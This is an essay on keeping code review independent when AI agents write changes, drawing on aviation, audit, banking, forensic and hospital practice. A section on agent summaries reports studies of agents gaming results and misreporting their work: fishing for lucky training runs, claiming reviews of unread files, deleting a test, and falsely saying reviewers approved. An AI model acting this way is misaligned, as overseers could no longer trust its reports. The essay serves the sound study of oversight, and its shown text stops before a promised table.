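US airlines must have some maintenance work inspected before a plane flies again, including any work that could endanger the flight if done badly. The federal rules, published in the eCFR as *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, forbid anyone to inspect their own work. Inspectors must be under the control of an inspection unit while they inspect, and the airline must separate inspection from maintenance below the level of the manager who runs both. Only that manager or the inspection unit's own supervisors can overrule an inspector, so a maintenance supervisor can't.

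Inspectors and mechanics may therefore share a boss, as long as that boss is senior enough. At the password company, the engineering manager and the head of security could both report to the chief technology officer. She could overrule the security reviewer, but the engineering manager could not.

When a US employer health plan refuses to pay for treatment, the eCFR's *Claims procedure* bars the person who made that decision, and any subordinate of theirs, from deciding the appeal. Whoever decides it must not defer to the first decision. If the refusal rested on a medical judgement, the plan must also consult a health professional who didn't advise on the first decision and isn't a subordinate of anyone who did. Giving advice is therefore enough to disqualify an expert who didn't make the decision. But the rule doesn't exclude the first decision-maker's boss, who may have set the targets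 that led to the refusal.

Companies that handle card payments follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). When people review code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the "originating code author" and must know about secure coding and review techniques. Management must also approve the change before release. Someone with formal responsibility for releases can give that approval if they are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a change may need three people. A company can instead use automated review, which these conditions don't cover.

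The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) tell internal auditors, who check a company's operations from inside it, not to assess specific activities for which they used to be responsible. If the responsibility ended less than 12 months ago, the standards presume that the auditor's objectivity is impaired. This applies whether or not the auditor worked on the particular item under review.

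The two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act has the loosest test of the five. Article 14(5) does not exclude someone who took part in the work, and the Act's explanatory text allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system.

Only the payment-card standard could apply to the password feature itself, and only if the code were connected to systems that hold card data. The table shows how all five would treat the three volunteers if the company borrowed them, assuming that directing an agent counts as doing its work:

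| Rule | Engineer who directed the agent | Junior colleague who reports to her | Developer who ran the login system until June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline inspection | Barred | Barred while the engineer is the supervisor | Allowed, under an inspection unit |
| Health plan appeal | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Payment-card code review | Barred | Allowed, with the right skills | Allowed, with the right skills |
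| Internal audit | Barred | Barred, as part of the team under review | Presumed impaired until next June |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Allowed, as one of two | Allowed, as one of two | Allowed, as one of two |

The junior colleague is the most useful test case. A company that copied only the payment-card rule would let the engineer's subordinate approve her work, and its records would correctly show two different people. The health plan rule prevents this with a few extra words that a software company can easily copy.

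The twelve-month bar is harder to adopt. If no developer could review the login system within a year of being responsible for any part of it, a team of eight might have no eligible reviewer who understood it. The PCI Security Standards Council advises instead that reviewers should know the applications they read. But the two rules concern different jobs. A pull request reviewer judges one change, so it is usually enough that he did not work on it. The auditor of the whole reset feature judges decisions that the former login developer made in the spring, so the twelve-month bar makes sense for that job.

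### Someone who only wrote the prompt

Suppose a developer on the payments team wrote the agent's prompt, "let customers reset their passwords by text message", and did nothing else. The engineer ran the agent and corrected it. May the payments developer review the result?

The airline rule depends on who performed the work. If that means whoever edited the files, the agent performed it, and both the payments developer and the engineer could inspect the change because neither of them edited anything. The rule dates from the 1960s and was written for work done by people, so a company that copied its wording might not exclude anyone.

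The payment-card rule also doesn't settle who is the author of code that an agent wrote. Some companies have decided this themselves. The PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange* presents the policy of atsec, a security firm, which bars staff from treating AI tools as authors and holds them responsible for everything they produce with the tools. Under that policy the author is a person, but there may be more than one author if one person wrote the prompt and another steered the agent.

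Under the health plan rule, the payments developer could probably decide the appeal, because he made no decision about the finished code. But if the company treated his prompt as expert advice, it could not consult him as its expert on the appeal. An internal auditor who had written the prompt would face the twelve-month bar if writing it made him responsible for the feature. If the prompt was only advice, the head of internal audit would have to confirm that giving it did not impair his objectivity. The AI Act's rule would let him be one of the two people.

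How much a prompt settled affects how fairly its writer can review the result, but using this to choose the reviewer means somebody must judge how close each writer is to the result, and that person will often be the writer. The prompt here settled that codes would go out by text message, and left their length and lifetime to others. The payments developer who wrote it could fairly check whether the software counts wrong guesses. He is less likely to ask whether text messages were a good idea, even though a criminal can sometimes persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone. A ten-page prompt might settle almost everything, leaving its writer little to review fairly.

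A simpler rule is to treat anyone who wrote or edited the prompt for a task as an author of the resulting change. This will sometimes exclude a good reviewer, but most companies with more than a few developers can find someone else.

Standing instructions need an exception, because the people who write them influence every change the agents make. Excluding those people from all reviews would rule out the security reviewer, who wrote the standard for reset codes. The security reviewer can still review changes, as long as someone else judges the standard itself.

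Deliberate sabotage is another reason to have someone other than the author review the work. The P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for protecting software supply chains, calls for peer review of both AI-generated code and code that a company develops itself. It considers review by another programmer essential for finding vulnerabilities added maliciously. An author who reviews her own code might find accidental mistakes by looking hard enough, but she won't report a way into customers' accounts that she planted herself.

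### Who controls the reviewer's work and money

A reviewer can meet every eligibility rule and still depend on the people whose work he judges. The three kinds of independence in the verification standard IEEE 1012 deal with this:

- *Technical independence* means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. The security reviewer would work out for himself what a safe password reset needs.
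- *Managerial independence* means that an organisation separate from the developers and their project managers runs the review. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and it can report what it finds without the developers' permission.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the review budget. If a feature runs late, the engineering manager can't make up the cost by cutting the security review from 20 hours to five.

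As Ghanem describes the standard, verification is fully independent only if the organisation doing it has technical, managerial and financial independence. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee all three. A consultant who has never met the engineer has technical independence, but if the engineering manager chooses her, pays her from his budget and decides whether to renew her contract, she lacks financial independence and probably managerial independence too. An employee in the security department may be better protected from the manager's influence.

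Ghanem also points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots if they use the same AI model. Reporting lines can't correct that, so the company has to consider separately which tools its reviewer uses.

Pay can undermine a reviewer even when the right department sets it. The eCFR's *Claims procedure* bars US disability benefit plans from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support refusing benefits. A similar rule for software would forbid managers from rewarding a reviewer for being likely to approve changes. The Institute of Internal Auditors similarly warns against pay that depends mainly on the opinions of the managers under review. But it also warns against measuring auditors by the number of problems they find. A security reviewer who earned a bonus for every objection would have a reason to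 raise trivial ones.

Banks and other large organisations commonly arrange these jobs using the *three lines model*, which the same institute revised in 2020. People in the first line, such as the engineer, do the work and manage its risks. The second line, which would include the security reviewer, supplies expertise, monitors risks and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines how well the other two are working and answers to the board of directors or other governing body.

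In the model, the second line is part of management. The security reviewer is independent of the engineer, but both report to the same chief executive, who may want the feature out by Friday. The internal auditor has more protection because she can go to the board directly. She should examine the security reviewer's approvals as well as the engineer's code, because after approving 500 changes he is part of the release process too.

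An auditor who takes on operating work loses some of this protection. If the company asked its head of internal audit to maintain the list of commands that agents may run, the Institute of Internal Auditors would require someone outside the audit department to oversee any audit of that list.

### Effective challenge in banks

US bank regulators now place less weight on the organisation chart. They want banks to subject their models, such as the statistical formulas used to predict which borrowers will default, to "effective challenge". In 2011, the Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. It said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

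The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced the 2011 text. Effective challenge now requires people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Independence replaces incentives in this list, although the guidance still mentions conflicts between the reporting lines of model developers and validators. It also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

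That sentence gives software companies less freedom than it might seem to. The guidance sets no enforceable requirements, and it excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these kinds of AI. So a bank that lets an agent rewrite its login code can't cite this guidance to justify leaving the review with the agent's own team.

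However, the definition works well for software as a test of an individual reviewer. It covers whether the reviewer's objections change anything, which eligibility rules leave out. If the security reviewer has objected to 30 changes this year and the company released all 30 unaltered, his independence has not helped customers.

A careless outsider can be a worse reviewer than a careful colleague, as the regulators say. But reviewers may not stay careful when the people they review can choose and pay them. A large experiment in India tested the effect of changing that arrangement.

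### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement, and the rest kept the old one.

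The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

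This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers chose at random which plants switched and could compare the auditors' readings with someone else's. But it doesn't show which part of the arrangement made the difference, because random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus were all introduced together. A company that copied only one of them might get much less benefit.

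Reviewing a pull request also differs from measuring chimney dust, because a technician can check a reading by measuring again, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about whether code is safe. Gujarat's auditors were outside firms competing for clients, and their readings look more like deliberate misreporting than like an employee being slightly lenient with a colleague. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary software company.

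Many software teams let the author of a change pick its reviewer, much as Gujarat's plants picked their auditors. An engineer in a hurry soon learns which colleagues approve changes quickly. The company can instead have its software choose a reviewer at random from a list of qualified people, and ask a second person to review a sample of the changes without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

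### Boeing's delegated reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft are safe, but it relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of the checking. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had authority to judge on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US House transportation committee found in its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that some of the delegated employees had raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Their colleagues dismissed these concerns or didn't investigate them properly,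 and the employees did not pass them on to the FAA.

The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of delegated employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that these employees were independent enough.

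The case shows that having knowledgeable reviewers was not enough. Some of them asked the right questions, but colleagues who had to deliver the aircraft answered them. The inquiries can't show that a different reporting line would have prevented the crashes, because Boeing also withheld information from the FAA and the FAA made its own mistakes.

In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who could hold this authority and prohibited managers from interfering with the people who held it. Boeing also reorganised, but an expert panel required by Congress reported in February 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation without removing them. The panel singled out salaries and the rankings that decide whom to furlough. Changing a reviewer's reporting line may therefore still leave his old boss with a say in his pay.

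### What distance costs

The FAA had good reason to use Boeing's employees, who knew the aircraft. A reviewer from another department may need an hour to understand what the engineer could explain in a minute, and may miss a flaw that depends on how two old parts of the system interact. One remedy is to rotate developers through the security team for six months at a time, and not let them review changes they worked on. But a developer who expects to return to the engineering manager has a reason to please him during the rotation. The head of security should therefore write the developer's appraisal for those six months, and the engineering manager should have no power to revise it.

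Independent reviewers also tend to get involved late. By the time the security reviewer sees a pull request, the agent has finished, and the engineer may have promised the feature to a customer. Banks have the same problem. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it, but expects the bank to then consider controls such as limits on the model's use. The password company could let its own staff try the reset feature on test accounts during the review, so that nobody loses a real account if the feature is unsafe.

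The third cost is that a company can ignore a reviewer who has no part in its daily work. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a commentary on banking, reports that some senior executives in charge of model risk privately wonder whether their boards care about it, but wouldn't dare ask openly. Reviewers outside the company can also be overruled. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including some who wanted the 737 MAX's rudder cable better protected against debris from a failing engine.

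The airline maintenance rules partly solve this by specifying the few people who may overrule an inspector. The password company could give that power to the chief technology officer alone, require her to write down her reasons, and send a copy to the internal auditor. She would also have to agree before anyone dismissed the security reviewer or moved him to another job. She could still ignore him, but the decision would be recorded under her name.

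For the change waiting while he is on holiday, the former login developer is the best of the three volunteers because he took no part in it and doesn't report to the engineer. For the afternoon, he should answer to the head of security, who can also deal with the engineering manager if the review runs past Friday.

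## Running the review so that it stays independent

The pending change lets customers tick a "remember me" box and stay logged in for 30 days. The former login developer, who is standing in as its reviewer, opens the pull request and sees the agent's summary, a list of what it did with a green tick beside each item. Below it the engineer has written, "Tried this myself, just needs a sign-off." Before reading any code, the reviewer already knows that everyone expects him to approve the change.

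A reviewer who has already seen an answer can still disagree with it. But he is likely to check whether it is plausible instead of working out his own, and the company's records will look the same either way. Ghanem argues that a person's independence from a machine declines with exposure to it, so an organisation has to protect that independence in the way it runs the review. On this account, someone who reads the machine's verdict first becomes more likely to miss what the machine missed. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures this overlap.

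### Two nurses and one dose

In children's hospitals, a nurse may not give some medicines until a colleague has checked the dose. Suppose a 12-kilogram child needs 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup contains 24 milligrams per millilitre. The right volume is 7.5 millilitres. The first nurse can hand over the prescription and ask her colleague to work out the volume, or she can hold up the syringe and say, "7.5, yes?" The second is a *primed* check, because the colleague hears the answer before starting.

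*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often nurses did each kind of double-check. Observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

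Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them (92.5%), an independent check for 36 (1%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

For these doses, double-checking made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one, but the margin of error ran from 0.65 to 1.21, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm. Nearly all the checks were primed, so this result applies to primed checks. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking prevents errors, so the case for it needs other evidence.

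Nurses did better when they chose to double-check. Policy left the decision to them for another 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for the double-checked doses as for the rest, and the errors tended to be less serious. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure may get more of her colleague's attention than one who just needs a signature. But careful nurses may ask more often, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

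Research on double-checking by nurses has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking is better than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define or examine nurses' adherence to independent checking. Hospital records don't show whether a check was independent either because, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, a double-check recorded as complete can be anything from a separate calculation to a quick confirmation.

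Primed checks also take time. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A software company that requires a second approval but lets the reviewer read the first one beforehand may also be using reviewers' time for little benefit.

### Five points that were not in the fingerprint

A mistake in fingerprint examination shows how a known answer changes what an examiner sees. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. A computer search produced a list of similar prints, and an FBI examiner concluded that the fingerprint matched one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks,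 until Spanish police traced the fingerprint to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated how this happened. The first examiner had marked 15 points where the print from the bag seemed to match Mayfield's. Ten of these later turned out to match Daoud's print too, so the two men's prints were unusually alike. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the print from the bag, taken alone, gave little or no reason to mark them.

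None of the five features was among the seven the examiner had marked before he saw Mayfield's prints. He seems to have noticed them in Mayfield's clear print and then thought he saw them in blurred parts of the other print. The investigators called this circular reasoning.

The FBI also convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts, who concluded that knowledge of the first result had "tainted" the later examinations. They recommended blind verification, in which the verifier doesn't know what anyone else has concluded.

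Separate reporting lines didn't prevent the error. Mayfield's own lawyers chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who knew the FBI's conclusion and also matched the print to Mayfield. Moses later said that after he counted eight points of agreement, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

One case can't prove that a blind verifier would have avoided the mistake. The ten real similarities might have misled anybody, and the investigators counted them as a major cause. The case gives firmer evidence that the order in which an examiner sees information matters, because the five false points appeared only after the examiner had seen Mayfield's prints.

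The FBI had changed its procedure by the time of the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Examiners now had to finish and write down their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print. The laboratory also had written procedures for blind verification. Examiners can still change their minds after seeing the suspect's print, but there is now a record of what they saw before.

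### Judging before the machine's answer appears

Making people commit to a judgement first also seems to help when the other party is a machine. Ghanem cites a 2021 test of *cognitive forcing functions* by Buçinca and colleagues, describing these as designs that require a person to form a judgement before the machine's answer appears, and reports that they reduced over-reliance on the machine.

A company that adopts this method should count the good changes its reviewers hold back as well as the bad ones, because reviewers can become less over-reliant without judging any better. A reviewer who refused everything would never accept a wrong answer, but would also block every good change.

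The method also needs some adapting for code review. A nurse can write down the answer to a dose calculation in advance because it is a single number, but a pull request with 600 changed lines has no such answer. Before reading the code, the former login developer can write down what the change ought to do and how it might go wrong. After reading it, he can write down whether he would approve it.

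### What agents leave out of their summaries

These measures would be less necessary if agents' summaries were complete. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of training AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

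Both models reported better results than that. When they were stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

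Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer could have checked them line by line and still concluded that the methods worked. The reviewer would have needed the list of runs to find the problem.

An honest report can mislead a reviewer too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

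One question was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent tried six measurements taken from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such measurement would. The expert who graded the work called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. A reviewer who checked only whether the report was truthful would have passed it, because the error was in concluding too much from the evidence.

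The graders in this study knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. A separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised some of the same main objections. But that agent never accepted any draft, so its agreement is weak support.

Reviews of existing files are closer to the former login developer's work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. They counted a file as read if the run's record showed that the agent had seen just one distinctive line of it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In four fifths of those runs, the final report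 either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Serious cases are much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. The two rates differ partly because Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in a long reading task, while Zhang counted only severe cases in ordinary work. Even at 2%, a company whose agents open 300 pull requests a day could expect about six severe cases daily.

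Even when an agent honestly reports that a task is done, it may mean little more than that its own tests passed. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents declared a request finished once their tests passed, even if the tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the mistake was rarely found later.

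### What to show first and what to hold back

The former login developer should read the task as the company wrote it before he opens the pull request. From that he lists what the change must do and what could go wrong. Then he reads the code and tries the feature himself. He reads the agent's summary, the engineer's comment and any earlier approvals last.

The reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the agent wrote for him, such as a log of the commands it ran and their results, because the agent's commentary on those results is only a claim. EconoTimes reports in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* that 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects, and that the research highlighted the limits of checking only the final manuscript. For a pull request, the reviewer should at least run the tests again and add one of his own.

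Some facts have no bearing on the code, such as that the engineer is the best in the company or that the chief executive has promised the feature by Friday. In the Mayfield case, the lawyer was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorism suspect, and neither fact was relevant to comparing the ridges of a fingerprint. ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* reports that one examiner admitted the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically at somebody without those characteristics.

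The obvious objection is that a reviewer without context will be slow and often wrong. He may spend 15 minutes looking for something the engineer could have pointed to at once, or report a danger that another part of the system already prevents. After enough false alarms, engineers will assume his next warning is false too.

The company can avoid much of this by giving the reviewer facts and withholding conclusions. It can safely share anything that existed before the change, such as a map of the system, the security standard or the old tests, and leave anything written to explain or defend the change until later. This separation isn't perfect, because agents also leave comments in the code. The reviewer will see a comment such as "safe, checked elsewhere" alongside the code it refers to, and should treat it as a claim to test.

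The reviewer should take any remaining questions first to a colleague who knows the system but didn't work on the change. If only the engineer who worked on it knows the answer, he can ask her in writing for a fact. For example, he can ask "Which job deletes expired logins?" and look up the job she names. If he asks "Have you dealt with expired logins?", he invites her to say yes, and then he has her verdict before he has formed his own.

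### One pull request in two stages

In a two-stage reply, the reviewer records his judgement before seeing the engineer's explanation. The engineer then answers each point, and the reviewer considers those answers when deciding what to change. His first judgement stays on the record even if he revises it.

When a customer ticks the "remember me" box, the company's server gives the browser a long random code, called a token, which the browser later presents instead of a password. In its summary, the agent might accurately report that web logins last 30 days, tokens are random, logging out deletes the token, and all 41 tests pass. If the former login developer started with that summary, he could confirm all four statements and approve the change in ten minutes.

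He starts from the task instead, and writes down three things that should end a remembered login: logging out, 30 days passing, and a new password. Then he logs in to a test account from two browsers, ticks the box in both, resets the password in one and reloads the page in the other. The second browser is still logged in. A thief with a customer's laptop would keep access to her account even after she reset her password.

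Reading the code, he also notices that nothing in the change deletes expired tokens, although the company's privacy rules forbid keeping old login records, and that a login lasts 90 days in the phone app. He records "do not merge", lists his three findings and marks which should block the change. The marking matters because a serious fault can be easy to miss in a long, unranked list. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews contained many of the experts' most serious criticisms, but they also contained so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight.

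Now he reads the summary, and the engineer replies:

| Finding recorded first | Engineer's explanation | What the reviewer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking: a password reset leaves other devices logged in | The task didn't mention resets | Repeats the test and gets the same result | Finding stands |
| Minor: nothing deletes expired tokens | An older nightly job deletes them | Runs the job on the test system, and the expired token disappears | Finding withdrawn |
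| Blocking: phone logins last 90 days, but the task sets 30 | A product manager asked for 90 on Tuesday | Finds the message, but the task still has 30 | Accountable owner decides |

The second finding was a false alarm that took the reviewer and the engineer a few minutes to resolve. The reviewer withdrew it because he saw the token disappear. The engineer's confidence alone would not have been a good enough reason. The third finding came from a changed requirement, not a coding error. The engineer and the product manager had made the change in a chat message, and none of the three has the authority to settle it alone.

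For the first finding, he tells the engineer what must happen after a reset but leaves the code to her and the agent, so that he can still review the next version as an outsider. He also asks for a corrected summary that covers the reset behaviour and the phone app. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, developers and agents who take up the work later will depend on that record, and a false one can leave them with wrong assumptions.

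The procedure takes longer than an ordinary review. Suppose it adds ten minutes to the usual 20. Five reviewers working two hours a day could then handle 20 risky changes instead of 30. In the earlier example, reviewers found 5.4 of the nine serious flaws in those 30 changes, or 60%. If the 20 riskiest changes contain seven of the nine flaws, reviewers would have to find 77% of those seven to catch as many as before. Nobody has shown that blind review improves detection by that much.

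Most changes don't justify the full procedure. Reviewers can read the task first and the summary last for every change they open, since this adds almost no time. The written first judgement and the formal reply are worth reserving for work such as logins, payments and changes to the tests themselves, where a missed flaw could do much more harm than usual.

### When the two still disagree

Suppose the engineer rejects the first finding. She says that customers hate having to log in again and that other companies handle logins the same way. She has worked at the company for nine years, and the reviewer has to work with her again next month.

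Rank seems to have mattered in the Mayfield case. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer* reports that the expert panel found the first examiner was a high-ranking supervisor and two colleagues were afraid to contradict him. FBI policy at the time didn't require the verifier to record the basis for his agreement, and he didn't. A blind first judgement makes dissent easier because the reviewer doesn't know whether he is contradicting his seniors. Once that judgement is in writing, he would have to explain any change to it, which gives him some protection against pressure to change it.

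The engineer should not be able to end the argument by finding somebody who agrees with her. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had access to several AI reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient, and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. They also responded to basic criticisms of their methods by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without improving the methods. An engineer can do the same by adding "resets do not affect other devices" to the description, which would make the description accurate but leave the thief logged in.

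It is better to split the dispute into a question of fact and a question of policy. Anyone can check whether the second browser stays logged in by repeating the test. The accountable owner decides whether it should. To stay independent, the owner can read both positions in writing, without names attached, and write down an answer before hearing from either side. If the owner sides with the engineer, the change may go ahead, but the reviewer's finding stays in the record beside the decision. The company will want that finding if a customer reports that a stolen laptop could still open her account a week after she changed her password.

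## Measuring what the second reviewer adds

The former login developer caught a flaw that the engineer had missed, but one catch doesn't show how much a separate reviewer adds, because he may miss the next flaw as easily as she missed this one. To measure what the reviewer adds, the company has to count the flaws that both the producer and the reviewer miss, and check whether there are more than it would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

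### Why two people miss the same flaws

Let *x* stand for one piece of work, such as the "remember me" box. The producer, meaning the engineer and her agent together, puts a serious flaw into it with probability *b(x)*. If the flaw is there, the reviewer misses it with probability *t(x)*. The chance that a flaw escapes on that piece of work is therefore *b(x)* × *t(x)*, and the company's escape rate is the average of this product over all its work. Writing E[ ] for an average, a standard identity splits the result into two parts:

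E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E[*b*] is the share of changes that contain a flaw, and E[*t*] is the reviewer's average miss rate. Their product is the escape rate if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to where the producer makes mistakes. The last term, the covariance, corrects for any relationship between the two. It is positive if the reviewer's miss rate tends to be higher on work where the producer is more likely to make mistakes, and negative if it tends to be lower there.

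Suppose half the company's changes are easy and half are hard. The producer gets 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws in easy changes and 30% in hard ones. On average, 5% of changes have a flaw and the reviewer misses 20%, so multiplying the averages predicts 10 escapes per 1,000 changes. The true figure is 14, because most flaws are in the hard changes, where the reviewer misses more. The difference of four is the covariance between the producer's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate.

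Ghanem applies this formula to software that AI systems write and check, but the idea is much older. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied a method in which several programmers separately write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. For each input, they considered the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. They proved that two programs chosen at random fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have never met.

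Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran a million more on each. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the tests. More than one failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of those.

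Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of those cases. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the ones Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small problem they had set. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment on the same problem with 48 programs written by AI agents. The result held, with 429 coincident failures where independence predicted 115. Both experiments give good reason to expect a positive covariance between a producer and a reviewer, but neither included a reviewer, so they can't show how large it is.

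Sharing materials can make the overlap complete. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of status codes. The table gave the wrong meanings for some codes, so comparing the two checks could never reveal the errors. Somebody found them by going back to the catalogue's own documentation. A reviewer who tests the login code with a script that the engineer's agent wrote could have the same problem.

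### The coincident-failure ratio

Nobody can observe *b(x)* and *t(x)* for every piece of work, so Ghanem proposes a ratio that a company could estimate from counts. The coincident-failure ratio, ρ (rho), is the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected if the producer's and reviewer's failures were independent. That expected rate is the producer's flaw rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on *seeded faults*, which are errors that someone unconnected with the producer has deliberately put into the work.

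Suppose 5% of the producer's changes have a flaw, and the reviewer misses 20% of seeded faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 have a flaw, and under independence 10 of those would escape. If the reviewer actually misses half of the producer's own flaws, 25 escape, so ρ is 25 divided by 10, or 2.5. Dividing the reviewer's two miss rates, 50% by 20%, gives the same answer.

A ρ of 1 means that the reviewer is no worse at finding this producer's flaws than at finding anyone else's. The reviewer may still be poor overall, since one who misses 90% of everyone's flaws also has a ρ of 1.

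A high ρ can also have a dull explanation. If the seeded faults are obvious typing errors and the producer's own flaws are subtle, every reviewer will miss more of the producer's flaws, whether or not they share her blind spots. The best way to rule this out is to give the same material to someone who took no part in the work. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

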